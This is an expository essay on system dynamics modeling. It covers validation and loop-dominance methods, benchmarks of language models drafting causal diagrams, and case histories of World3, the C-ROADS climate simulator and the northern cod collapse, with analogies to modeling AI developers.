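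A simple energy balance exposed the error. No such law governs pressure or public concern, so an equally absurd model of AI companies could go unnoticed. But modelers can similarly check that a company's staff at the end of the year equals its staff at the start plus hires minus departures, and that its cash adds up in the same way. It also helps to measure restraint separately instead of inferring it from pressure. In the two-year example, a record of new rules and lawsuits would immediately distinguish the models.

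Precise numbers from a model with many links can obscure how little data supports them. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* uses US data from 2000 to 2024 to simulate the economic effects of AI. It projects that, without intervention, DeepSeek's expansion may raise US unemployment to 6.5 percent by 2035 and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to 0.52. The coefficient rose from 0.411 to 0.447 over the 24 years of data, so it would have to rise more than four times as fast to reach the projected level. DeepSeek existed for only the last two of those years, so the data provide very little evidence about its long-run effect. The economist William Nordhaus similarly criticized Forrester's *World Dynamics* in 1973 for lacking data.

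The RAND model of AI leads handles the problem better by drawing its parameters from wide ranges and reporting how often each outcome occurs. But this covers only uncertainty about the parameter values, and an error in the model's structure would affect all 4,000 runs.

### Finding the loops that drive a simulation

Once a model runs, the modeler still has to work out why it behaves as it does. In a small model, the modeler can examine the loops one by one. Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* model has 43,722,744 loops, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020), so software has to search for the important ones.

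An older method uses the solutions λ. In the two-equation model, the swings grow or fade at the rate (g − 1/τ)/2. Raising g by 0.1 raises that rate by 0.05, while changing k has no effect on it. The method therefore directly identifies g and τ as the places to intervene. However, it requires smooth equations, and modelers sometimes have to alter a model before they can analyze it.

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, proposed a method that uses only the values from an ordinary simulation. It gives each link a score for every time step. If x affects z, the size of the score is

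|change in z due to x alone| / |total change in z|

and its sign is that of the link. Suppose that in one month the reinforcing loops raise the growth rate of pressure by 3 points and restraint lowers it by 2, for a net rise of 1. The scores of the two links are +3 and −2. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop's score. Schoenberg and colleagues call a loop, or a group of loops, dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the model's stocks over a chosen period.

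The method is useful for studying AI developers because the dominant loop can change during a run. Rivalry might explain most of the change in one year and computing bills most of it in the next. The scores are also easy to plot next to the simulation's results. Two of the method's three inventors worked at isee systems, and *The Concept of Average Loop Impact* (2020) notes that the company's modeling program, Stella Architect, included the method from 2020.

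A loop gets a score of zero while any variable in it is constant. That makes sense for explaining change, but it can mislead someone looking for safeguards. A liability law might deter recklessness for years without changing, and the analysis would show its loop as inactive. Dominance also depends on the structure the modeler chose. For the two models that fit the same two years of data, the analysis would identify delayed restraint as dominant in one and natural leveling off in the other.

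### Diagrams drafted by language models

Language models can now turn a written description into a causal loop diagram within a minute, and people have started using them for this. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on this task and on following a user's instructions. The best scored 92.9 percent overall. The descriptions in the first task used invented nouns, so the language models had to rely on the text instead of what they already knew.

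Language models are worse at finding the causes in a real situation than at translating a simple description into a diagram. In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) reported that seven language models scored 83 to 100 percent on translation. On three tests in which experts had decided which causal links a diagram needed, no language model passed more than one. Overall scores for building simulation models with equations were only 52 to 63 percent. The language models were also much better at pointing out errors in a discussion (71 to 100 percent) than at fixing them when building a simulation model (0 to 43 percent). Three tests are too few to rank the language models, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores may understate what current language models can do.

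In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) found that eight commercial models passed between 75 and 89 percent of 53 diagram tests. When the instructions limited the number of links, these models added too many about a third of the time. Most of the models Leitch ran locally did badly at extending an existing diagram, because they dropped old links and invented new ones that closed loops. Leitch ran each test with a single random seed, so some results may be due to luck.

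An invented link in a feedback diagram matters more than a wrong detail in a summary, because it can create an entire loop. Suppose a text describes accidents leading to public concern, and concern leading to stricter testing. If a language model adds a link from stricter testing to fewer accidents, it creates a balancing loop. That loop may well exist, but the text contained no evidence for it, and a reader of the diagram cannot tell which links came from the text.

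Schoenberg and Girard's team also worried that language models would leave out the views of people who write little online, and that modelers who could produce diagrams easily would stop before building a simulation. Both are real risks for a model of AI companies. Most people who know how a launch decision was made are bound by confidentiality, so a language model has to rely on what journalists, executives and former employees have published. A modeler can learn more by interviewing the staff who ran the tests.

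Equations also need numbers, and machine-written wikis contain estimates of many quantities that nobody has measured. Modelers should not treat these estimates as data. If a wiki gives a figure for how much competition shortens testing, the modeler should find the measurement behind it and cite that instead. If there isn't one, the modeler should invent a range, label it as invented, and check whether the conclusion holds across the whole range.

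## The record in climate and environmental policy

Researchers have modeled environmental problems with system dynamics for more than fifty years, long enough to judge the results. A model can succeed by describing the system correctly, improving people's understanding of it, or changing their decisions. Success on one standard doesn't guarantee success on another, since officials may ignore an accurate model or be persuaded by an inaccurate one.

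### Growth and limits in World3

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. World3 extends the model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*, and its main stocks are population, industrial capital, farmland, nonrenewable resources and pollution.

Two reinforcing loops produce growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more goods, some of which go into building new factories. Scarcity and damage create balancing loops. As miners exhaust the best ores, each ton takes more capital to extract, which leaves less for new factories. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay. Because of this delay, population and industry can grow beyond what land and resources can support, and then they fall.

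A simple example shows why larger reserves may only postpone the fall. Suppose the world starts by using a resource at a rate of 1 unit a year, and the rate grows by 3 percent a year. After t years it has used

(e^(0.03t) − 1) / 0.03

units. A stock of 100 units runs out after 46 years and a stock of 200 after 65, so doubling the stock buys only 19 more years.

Meadows's team ran World3 under many assumptions. In the "standard run", which continues past policies, industry and then population collapse as resources dwindle. With twice the resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse instead. In another run, living standards hold steady because people limit births and investment and adopt cleaner technology early enough.

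The book's conclusion was conditional, though readers often mistake one of these runs for its forecast. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book concluded that food, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply this century if humanity kept pursuing growth without regard for environmental costs. In a passage quoted in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praised Meadows for always stressing that the team was not making predictions. But the world did go on pursuing growth, which met the forecast's condition, so it is fair to compare the standard run with what happened.

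### Measurement without data

In "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973), William Nordhaus objected that Forrester's earlier world model lacked data and left out prices and technical change.

Prices matter because they can create a balancing loop that acts before a resource runs out:

scarcity → (+) price → (+) recycling, substitutes and exploration → (−) scarcity

Technical change can matter even more. Suppose that in the example above, output grows by 3 percent a year but each unit of output needs 3 percent less of the resource each year. Resource use then stays constant, and the 100 units last 100 years instead of 46. If each unit needs 4 percent less each year, resource use shrinks by 1 percent a year and the stock never quite runs out. Leaving out technical change sets the yearly reduction at zero, which can determine whether the model projects a collapse.

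Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model. Forrester had also defended using estimates where data are missing, arguing in *Industrial Dynamics* that leaving out a factor because nobody has measured it is the same as assuming it has no effect, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. This is a good argument for including public concern in a model of AI companies, and also for including technical change in a world model.

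Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by RAND, that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model. A group at the University of Sussex wrote a rebuttal longer than *The Limits to Growth*, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. But Nordhaus said in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* that the MIT researchers' real contribution was trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. Forrester had published his equations, so critics could see that prices were missing.

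*The Limits to Growth* has sold 10 million copies, but the common misreading of its scenarios suggests that many readers did not understand it. Its effect on decisions is hard to isolate. Nordhaus (1992) pointed out that the debate found an eager audience because people were already worried about population growth and pollution, and oil prices began to soar soon afterward.

### Fifty years of data

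Several researchers have since compared World3 with real-world data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that 30 years of data fit the standard run best, and he found the same in 2012 with 40 years of data, according to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024). Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios, using a later version of World3 and adding measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. A Guardian article quoted by the forum user TADEAS reports that the data aligned well with the 1970s analysis, in which growth could end around 2030 and, in the worst case, collapse could follow about ten years later.

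These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. In the resource example, the worlds with 100 and 200 units have identical histories for 46 years, so data from year 40 could not distinguish them. World3 is less extreme, because scarcity begins to slow its economy before resources run out. But according to a commentary published by Resilience, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall only in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Turner therefore tested the model mostly on growth, which a model with prices, new technology and no collapse could also have matched. When the scenarios are close together, the choice of data for "pollution" or "resources" can also change which one fits best.

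The comparisons do rule out some errors. If industrial output had stagnated from 1980, or population had doubled by 1990, the standard run would have been wrong. A model that passes such a test deserves more confidence than an untested one, but only for the part of the run that the data cover.

Nebel and colleagues repeatedly adjusted World3's parameters to improve its fit. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. The parameters that changed most were the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time it takes to develop urban and industrial land.

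Recalibration changes a model's numbers but not its structure, so it can't address Nordhaus's objection that important loops are missing. It can also make a model hard to refute if each new calibration moves the collapse a few years further off. The next several years should provide a better test, because models with and without a collapse now make different predictions for them. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* argues that the recalibrated model implied a significant slump by 2025 and that vehicle production has not followed the model's curve for industrial output. This is the right kind of comparison, although one industry is a poor substitute for the whole economy.

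### Carbon in a bathtub

The C-ROADS climate model has the much narrower purpose of showing negotiators what countries' proposed emissions would do to the climate. The nonprofit Climate Interactive, MIT and the company Ventana Systems released it in 2009. It runs in about a second on a laptop.

Its core is a set of carbon stocks in the atmosphere, plants, soils and ocean. In 2018, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, put emissions of carbon dioxide at about twice the amount that land and oceans remove. In round numbers, suppose people emit 40 billion tons a year and nature removes 20. The atmosphere gains 20 billion tons a year. If emissions stop growing and stay at 40, it keeps gaining 20. If they fall by a quarter, it still gains 10. The amount in the atmosphere stops rising only when emissions are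 as low as removals. (Removals also change with the amount in the air and with temperature, and C-ROADS calculates those changes.)

Seawater chemistry limits how much additional carbon the ocean can absorb. Before industrialization, the ocean held about 60 times as much carbon as the atmosphere, but it absorbs additional carbon as if it had held only about 6 times as much. Its capacity to absorb more also shrinks as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises.

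The warming that carbon dioxide eventually causes depends on the logarithm of its concentration. If C(0) is the preindustrial concentration, C the new one and S the warming from a doubling, the model's equations give

warming = S × ln(C / C(0)) / ln 2.

C-ROADS normally sets S at 3°C, so a 50 percent rise in concentration eventually causes about 1.8°C of warming. The ocean heats up slowly, which delays the full effect.

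Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues (2013), in *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations*, checked the model against data going back to 1850. Its carbon dioxide concentrations were off by an average of 0.63 percent and its temperatures by about 0.13°C. Across scenarios ranging from very high to low emissions, its temperatures for 2100 were on average within 0.1°C of the projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published from much larger models.

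The developers calibrated C-ROADS to larger models, so its agreement with them shows that it is a good substitute for them, but not that they are right. Scientists can, however, test the physics behind all these models independently. Carbon is conserved, and laboratories can measure how it dissolves in seawater. C-ROADS therefore does well on both structure and fit, as Barlas requires of a model.

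Thawing permafrost releases methane, which causes more warming and more thawing, but the strength of this loop is hard to estimate from the data. The developers therefore set it to zero by default and warned that the model probably underestimates warming as a result. Forrester criticized leaving out effects because they are poorly measured, but here users can see the omission and change the setting.

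C-ROADS also leaves out the economy. Users have to supply future population, economic growth and emissions because, as Sterman and colleagues put it, these issues are "poorly constrained by data and contentious". A negotiator can use the model to find out how much warming a pledge implies, but not whether a country will keep it.

A sister model, En-ROADS, does simulate where emissions come from. *En-ROADS Technical Reference* (Siegel, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) says the model includes energy demand, supply and markets, and the damage that warming does to economic output. This answers the complaint that system dynamics models ignore prices. But the economic parts of En-ROADS deserve less confidence than the climate parts, because it is harder to check how investors will respond to a carbon tax in 2050 than how much carbon the ocean absorbs.

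### Do people understand accumulation?

John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney ran experiments on how well people reason about stocks and flows. They and other researchers found that even highly educated adults with training in science or mathematics make mistakes about bathtubs and bank accounts. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising as long as emissions exceed removals, but many people believe it will stop rising if emissions stop rising.

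People make the same error about a bathtub, so more facts about the climate are unlikely to correct it. This is the main argument for letting people experiment with a simulation. In a game called World Climate, participants play delegations to the United Nations climate talks, negotiate for one and a half to three hours, and enter their pledges into the C-ROADS simulation. In the organizers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short of limiting warming to 2°C. Many participants expect falling emissions to reduce the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, see it keep rising, and ask why. The delegations then negotiate again.

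Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of 2,042 participants, 42 percent gave usable answers. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change in average score divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually consider 0.3 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
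| Knowing that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The gain on accumulation is real progress on the problem C-ROADS was meant to solve, but about half of participants still answered incorrectly after hours on the subject. The study had no control group, so it isn't clear how much they would have learned from an ordinary class or from seeing the same questions twice.

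The researchers also found that people who began with little urgency or intention to act gained the most. They took this as evidence that the game works on people who are not yet engaged. The pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean, since people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time, even without an intervention. The same process would pull high scorers down, and their scores did fall slightly. A control group would have shown how much of the gain came from the game.

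People whose sense of urgency or hope rose more also tended to report larger increases in their intention to act, but people who learned more about accumulation did not. The negotiations and the emotions they provoke may therefore motivate participants more than what they learn from C-ROADS, which complicates the case for the model itself. The knowledge is still useful because someone who wants to act needs to know which policies work.

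Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that in a later evaluation of En-ROADS with more than 1,200 participants, many took action that they attributed to the simulation, with effects lasting for months. Another evaluation covered 949 decision-makers, including state representatives and executives, in 37 sessions. UMass Lowell (2026) reports that they became better at recognizing popular measures that achieve little, such as tree-planting programs, and that many said they had taken or planned to take steps such as supporting carbon pricing inside their companies. Only about 32 percent of participants in the second study, roughly 300 people, completed both surveys. Those who found the session useful may have been more likely to respond, and people can misjudge why they acted.

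An online experiment in Germany with 271 people, which did include a control group, suggested that using En-ROADS without a workshop can change people's beliefs about how well particular measures work. That supports the claim about understanding, although it takes much more than a change in beliefs to change the law.

People who helped build or promote the models also worked on the main workshop evaluations. They know the workshops well and have published their doubts, but they have an interest in finding that the workshops succeed. Independent researchers should repeat the studies.

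### Evidence of an effect on policy

Governments have used C-ROADS. According to its developers, the US State Department's climate envoy used it to analyze other countries' proposals, and department staff learned to run it. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built a version that covers China's provinces. The United Nations Environment Programme included C-ROADS results in its 2010 and 2011 assessments of the gap between countries' pledges and their climate goals.

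Climate Interactive's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts 379,844 people reached and 4,771 decision-makers engaged in one year. These figures show that there is demand for the models, but not that the models influenced policy. Evidence of influence would be something like a negotiator who changed a proposal after seeing the results, or a law that would have been weaker without them.

There is little sign that C-ROADS had a large effect on the talks themselves. *Climate Interactive* (Sterman, 2012) describes high hopes being "dashed" at the 2009 Copenhagen conference, when the model was already available. Two years later, its developers calculated that the confirmed pledges would lead to 4.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 5°C without new action. Negotiators could now see how inadequate the pledges were, but they did not close the gap. A better understanding of carbon doesn't settle countries'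 disagreements about who should pay and whether others will keep their word.

This doesn't prove that the model had no effect, since the pledges might have been weaker without it. By 2026, researchers expected current policies to lead to about 3.3°C of warming. That estimate rests on different assumptions from the 2011 one, and solar panels and batteries became far cheaper in the meantime, so we can't attribute the difference to the model.

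*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* describes a study comparing the tweets of 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS with those of 447 who had not, about 1.7 million tweets in all. This design can be more informative than the workshop surveys, which lack a comparison group. But politicians who agree to attend a climate workshop may already differ from those who don't, and tweeting about a carbon price is much easier than voting for one. A stronger study would take legislators who want to attend, invite a random half of them a year before the rest, and compare the bills each group sponsors and supports during that year.

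### What a model of AI developers would lack

C-ROADS is accurate because its builders could rely on the conservation of carbon, on concentration and temperature data going back to 1850, and on larger models that other scientists had tested. Someone modeling AI developers can check that staff and cash add up but has little else of that kind to rely on. Nobody has measured competitive pressure or public concern consistently for even ten years.

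The C-ROADS team left human decisions to the user because the data were too poor. Human decisions are most of what a model of AI developers has to explain, so such a model is more like World3 than C-ROADS and will probably face the objection Nordhaus made.

With a version of C-ROADS for AI, diplomats could enter a pledge, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses certain new models in its research, and calculate how many days of testing it would add and how much computing time it would take. They could not calculate how much safer the pledge would make the world, because there is no equation for AI risk like the one linking carbon dioxide to temperature.

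The lesson about accumulation would still apply to a company's stock of inadequately tested systems, since it requires only arithmetic. An executive could keep a promise to stop increasing the number of releases while that stock continued to rise. A workshop could teach this with a very small model, and researchers could test whether executives who attended understood it better than those still waiting to attend.

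## The record in fisheries

A model of a fishery has to include human behavior, which C-ROADS leaves to its users. Fish multiply on their own, but how many remain depends on how many boats owners buy and how large a catch governments allow. Both decisions rest on estimates of the number of fish, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

### How a steady catch empties the sea

The basic model treats fish as a stock that growth fills and fishing drains:

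dB/dt = r × B × (1 − B/K) − C

B is the weight of living fish, K the largest population the sea can support, C the yearly catch and r the growth rate when fish are scarce. More fish produce more young, which is a reinforcing loop. As B approaches K, food runs short and growth stops, which is a balancing loop.

Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 100. A stock of 20 grows by 6.4 a year, a stock of 50 by 10, and a stock of 80 by 6.4. The largest catch the fishery can sustain is therefore 10 a year, from a stock of 50. The table shows what happens if boats take 12 a year from a previously unfished stock.

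| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 100 | 69 | 56 | 46 | 33 | 8 |

The last fish are gone before year 26. The decline is slowest around year 13, when the stock is near 50 and shrinks by only 2 a year, so a manager might think the stock has stabilized. Cutting the catch to 10 in year 10 would be just enough to save the fishery, but the same cut in year 20 would fail, because a stock of 33 grows by only 8.9 a year.

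### Boats that need fish

Fishers spend their profits on more boats, which catch more fish and at first earn more profit. This reinforcing loop does not easily reverse when fish become scarce, because boats and jobs are harder to remove than to add. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, described the result as a ratchet. A run of good years encourages people to invest in boats and processing plants. When ordinary years return, the industry asks the government for help and receives subsidies that keep the extra boats fishing.

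For example, a fleet of 100 boats that grows by 10 percent in good years and shrinks by 10 percent in bad ones will have about 95 boats after ten alternating years. If subsidies reduce the bad-year losses to 2 percent, it will have about 146, even though fish are no more plentiful.

Anthropic's computing contracts, which it signed in good times and can't easily cancel, could work in a similar way. But chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than fishing boats, so a developer that stops buying them loses its excess capacity faster.

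### Overinvestment without rivals

*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998) found that people bought too many boats for a simulated fishery even when nobody else could take the fish. The usual explanation for overfishing is competition, since somebody else can catch any fish a captain leaves in the sea. The experiment removed competition by giving each of 83 participants, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, exclusive rights to their own copy of the same simulated stock. On average, they ended up with 60 percent more capacity than they needed and a stock 15 percent below its best level.

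In the simple model, a stock 15 percent below 50 still yields 9.8 a year instead of 10, so an error of that size wastes more money on boats than the lost fish are worth. But owners of idle boats then have a reason to demand a larger catch.

One likely cause of the error is that early catches from an unfished stock are larger than the stock can sustain. Fishing the stock down from 100 units to 50 provides 50 units once, in addition to each year's growth. A fleet sized for those first catches will be too large when only 10 units a year can be caught. In another experiment, Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, asked people to set reindeer quotas in a district where earlier herds had stripped the lichen. All of them set the quotas too high, which Moxnes attributes partly to static mental models, meaning that people neglected how the lichen would change over time.

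These experiments show that removing competition may not be enough. An AI developer with no rivals might still order too much computing power. Competition could still do harm, since rivals could make the same mistakes worse.

### How Canada overestimated its cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Foreign trawlers took most of a record catch of about 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock shrank until Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977. As the cod recovered, companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build plants, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992). In 1982 a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tons by 1987, but the total quota, including the foreign share, never exceeded 266,000 tons.

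Walters and Maguire (1996) write in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* that one way scientists' errors lead to overfishing is through optimistic long-term forecasts, which encourage people to build too many boats. A review panel led by Leslie Harris made a similar point in 1990, writing that every new vessel and loan "demands an increase in fish landings to justify the investments" (quoted in Emery).

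Scientists estimated the number of cod partly from the fleet's catch per unit of effort, for example the tons of fish a trawler catches per hour. If q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches, then

catch per unit of effort = q × B.

This measure tracks the stock only if q is constant. If the stock halves while better equipment doubles q, the catch rate doesn't change. Trawlers can also keep their catch rates high by fishing where cod gather to spawn, even when there are few cod elsewhere.

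In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), Baird, Bishop and Murphy explained how they and their colleagues in the Canadian fisheries department went wrong. Commercial catch rates more than tripled from 1978 to 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Research vessel surveys always suggested fewer fish than the catch rates did, and scientists usually settled on a number midway between the two estimates, with no good reason for weighting them equally.

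Then the 1986 survey found far more cod. Scientists already had reasons to distrust the low surveys of 1984 and 1985, when the water was unusually cold, so they accepted the high one. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tons. Three years later they thought the 1986 stock had been about 60 percent of that estimate. If so, a quota meant to take 16 percent of the fish would have taken about 27 percent.

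The errors could also feed on themselves:

investment in better boats → (+) catch per unit of effort → (+) estimated stock → (+) quota → (+) investment in better boats

The number kept rising after it had stopped measuring the right thing, as a benchmark does when it drifts under Goodhart's law. Owners improved their boats to catch more fish, not to inflate the number.

Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, found that fishing since 1977 had killed cod at at least twice the planned rate. Inshore fishermen in small boats had openly doubted the official estimates, and Harris thought scientists might have taken those doubts more seriously if they had been less committed to the idea that their strategy was working.

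Researchers still disagree about how much the catch rates mattered. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the historical stock using only research surveys. He found that commercial catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The timing also suggests that catch rates were only part of the problem, since scientists discovered their mistake more than three years before the government closed the fishery.

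### Three years of delay

In January 1989 scientists calculated that their target implied a catch of 125,000 tons. The fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tons to limit job losses. The new estimates implied that the stock would stay about the same size even at that quota. In March 1990 the minister rejected the Harris panel's advice to reduce that year's quota further, citing the hardship a cut would cause.

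The government lowered the quota to 120,000 tons in February 1992, after taking three years to reach the 1989 figure. By June, an international group of scientists estimated that the catch consistent with the target had fallen to 50,000 tons, less than half the 1989 figure.

From 1989 to 1991, boats caught about 620,000 tons of northern cod. At 125,000 tons a year, they would have caught 375,000 tons. The difference of about 250,000 tons is large compared with the 520,000 to 640,000 tons that scientists thought were left in 1992, although other causes would have killed many of the spared fish.

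In 1991 the fleet couldn't find enough cod to fill its 190,000-ton quota and caught only about 150,000 tons, so the quota didn't restrain it. Similarly, a cap on AI training runs would do nothing if it were larger than any run a company could afford.

Scientists were also too optimistic. Harris saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, and U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* predicted that the stock would grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tons. On July 2, 1992, the government closed the fishery for what it said would be two years, but the closure lasted until 2024. About 30,000 people lost their jobs almost immediately, according to Forward's *In cod we trust* (2026).

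### What killed the cod, and whether they have recovered

*Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concludes that increased fishing caused the cod stocks it examines to decline and often to collapse. The current official model attributes more of the deaths to natural causes. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the natural death rate rose from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 between 1992 and 1994. Without fishing, about 67 percent of fish survive a year at a rate of 0.4, compared with 8 percent at 2.5. The sea was extremely cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

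Both explanations may be right, since heavy fishing leaves fewer fish to survive a bad period. They are also hard to separate, because a model can count unreported catches as natural deaths, although the official model includes a correction meant to prevent this.

In June 2026 Canada declared northern cod healthy and raised the quota from 38,000 to almost 60,000 tons, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the label comes mostly from lower benchmarks and that the number of cod has not risen meaningfully. The second claim seems too strong, because the fisheries department's estimate of the spawning stock rose from 338,000 tons in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026.

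But the department concedes that repeatedly lowering its benchmarks has made the stock's status improve more than the amount of fish would justify. Lowering a benchmark can be reasonable, for instance if the sea now supports fewer cod. But to outsiders, it looks much like a company letting its goals erode by relaxing its safety standard, so people who revise a standard should have to publish their reasons.

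### What system dynamics added

The models that were wrong about northern cod were stock assessments, which mainstream fisheries scientists use to estimate how many fish there are and how fast they die. They are not a fair test of system dynamics, because a typical assessment takes catches as data and does not explain why owners buy boats or ministers delay cuts. System dynamics models can include these decisions. Dudley (2003), in *A Basis for Understanding Fishery Management Complexities*, argues that many seriously overfished stocks are well studied, so lack of data is not the main problem.

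One of the better-documented projects took place in Gloucester, Massachusetts, where catches of cod and other bottom-dwelling fish had fallen. A community group wanted to build a factory that would turn herring and mackerel into surimi, the fish paste in imitation crab. In *The “standard method”*, Otto and Struben (2003) describe building a model with the group during a 15-week course at MIT. They began with about 60 variables, narrowed them down and added one loop at a time. They discussed the results with federal fisheries scientists.

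The group hoped that boats would switch to herring and mackerel and give the other fish time to recover. Building the model showed that new boats might replace the ones that switched, and that a profitable factory would encourage other ports to copy it until herring and mackerel were overfished too. Delays in measuring the stocks made it harder to find a balance.

When the simulation began to produce numbers, the participants went from friendly skepticism to treating it as a "quantitative truth teller". Otto and Struben had to remind them to trust the general patterns more than the numbers.

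Otto and Struben (2004) report in *Gloucester Fishery* that the project helped fishermen and other residents communicate, define their problems and understand how the parts of the system interact. The community group also used the model to explain the factory's possible effects to a wider audience. Otto and Struben did not measure any effect on policy or on the number of fish, and they acknowledge that a single case can't show whether another method would have worked as well.

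### Testing a rule on many models

Management strategy evaluation lets researchers compare catch rules without deciding which model of a fishery is right. They build several plausible models, add errors like those in real surveys, and test each proposed rule on every model. They then look for a rule that does tolerably well even if the best-supported model is wrong. Ludwig and colleagues gave similar advice in 1993, when they urged managers to consider many hypotheses and favor actions that are robust to uncertainty.

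The next table applies the idea to the simple model, starting from an unfished stock of 100, and gives the size at which the stock settles. In the last column, surveys also overestimate the stock by 50 percent.

| Rule | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.2, surveys too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 8 a year | collapse | 72 | 84 | collapse |
| Catch 15% of the estimated stock | 25 | 63 | 75 | collapse |
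| Catch 10% of the estimated stock | 50 | 75 | 83 | 25 |

Someone who was sure that r is 0.4 would prefer the 15 percent rule, which yields 9.4 a year, to the 10 percent rule, which yields 7.5. The 10 percent rule gives up a fifth of that catch but is the only one that keeps the stock alive in all four cases. This result depends on which cases the researchers include, and the rule can still fail because of a danger that none of the models includes. Researchers could test rules for AI developers in the same way.

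Goethel, Lucey and colleagues studied three such evaluations, for Atlantic tunas, Atlantic herring and eastern oysters. They argue that involving the people a rule affects can make it easier to put into practice, because people resist opaque decisions.

Adopting a rule in advance can also reduce political delay, since a minister no longer has to propose each cut. Canada has adopted such a rule to guide the yearly quota for the cod south of Newfoundland, but the stock has not yet recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada puts the chance that the stock is below its critical limit at more than 99 percent, and it has been in the critical zone since 2000. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reported in November that the efforts to rebuild the stock had not worked. The rule may be too weak, or it may have come too late for a stock with little natural growth left.

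### Catch shares

Under catch shares, each fisherman or company owns a fixed percentage of the total quota and can often sell that share. If catching less now allows the total catch to rise later from 8 to 10 units a year, the owner of a 10 percent share gains 0.2 units a year. Owners also do not need to race, because nobody else can legally catch their share.

The best-known evidence for catch shares is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), in which Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared fisheries around the world with and without them. The effect of the shares is hard to isolate in such a comparison because governments may introduce them first in fisheries that are already well run. Governments also usually set a firm limit on the total catch at the same time, and that limit alone could produce most of the benefit.

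Southwestern Nova Scotia is an example of what can happen when the total quota is too high, even if fishers own shares of it. When Canada introduced individual transferable quotas, a form of catch share, for cod there, managers set the 1991 limit at 26,000 tons based on a perceived need for more quota under the new system, not on the usual biological targets. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026) estimates that the spawning stock in the area was 2,666 tons in 2025, or 24 percent of the critical limit. One stock can't show that catch shares fail in general, and other things may have harmed these cod over those 34 years.

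Moxnes's experiment is another reason for caution. The participants owned the whole fishery, which is a stronger right than any catch share, and they still bought too many boats.

### What came from models and what from rules

The clearest gains in these cases followed enforceable limits on who could fish or how much. After Canada took control of its waters in 1977 and cut foreign fleets' quotas, northern cod increased about two and a half times between their mid-1970s low and 1984. Stock assessments contributed little to this recovery, because the fleet was killing fish at twice the rate scientists intended. Much of the growth came from large generations of young cod. Pacific salmon also did well after managers let more fish spawn and countries reduced fishing on the high seas, according to Ludwig and colleagues, though ocean conditions probably helped.

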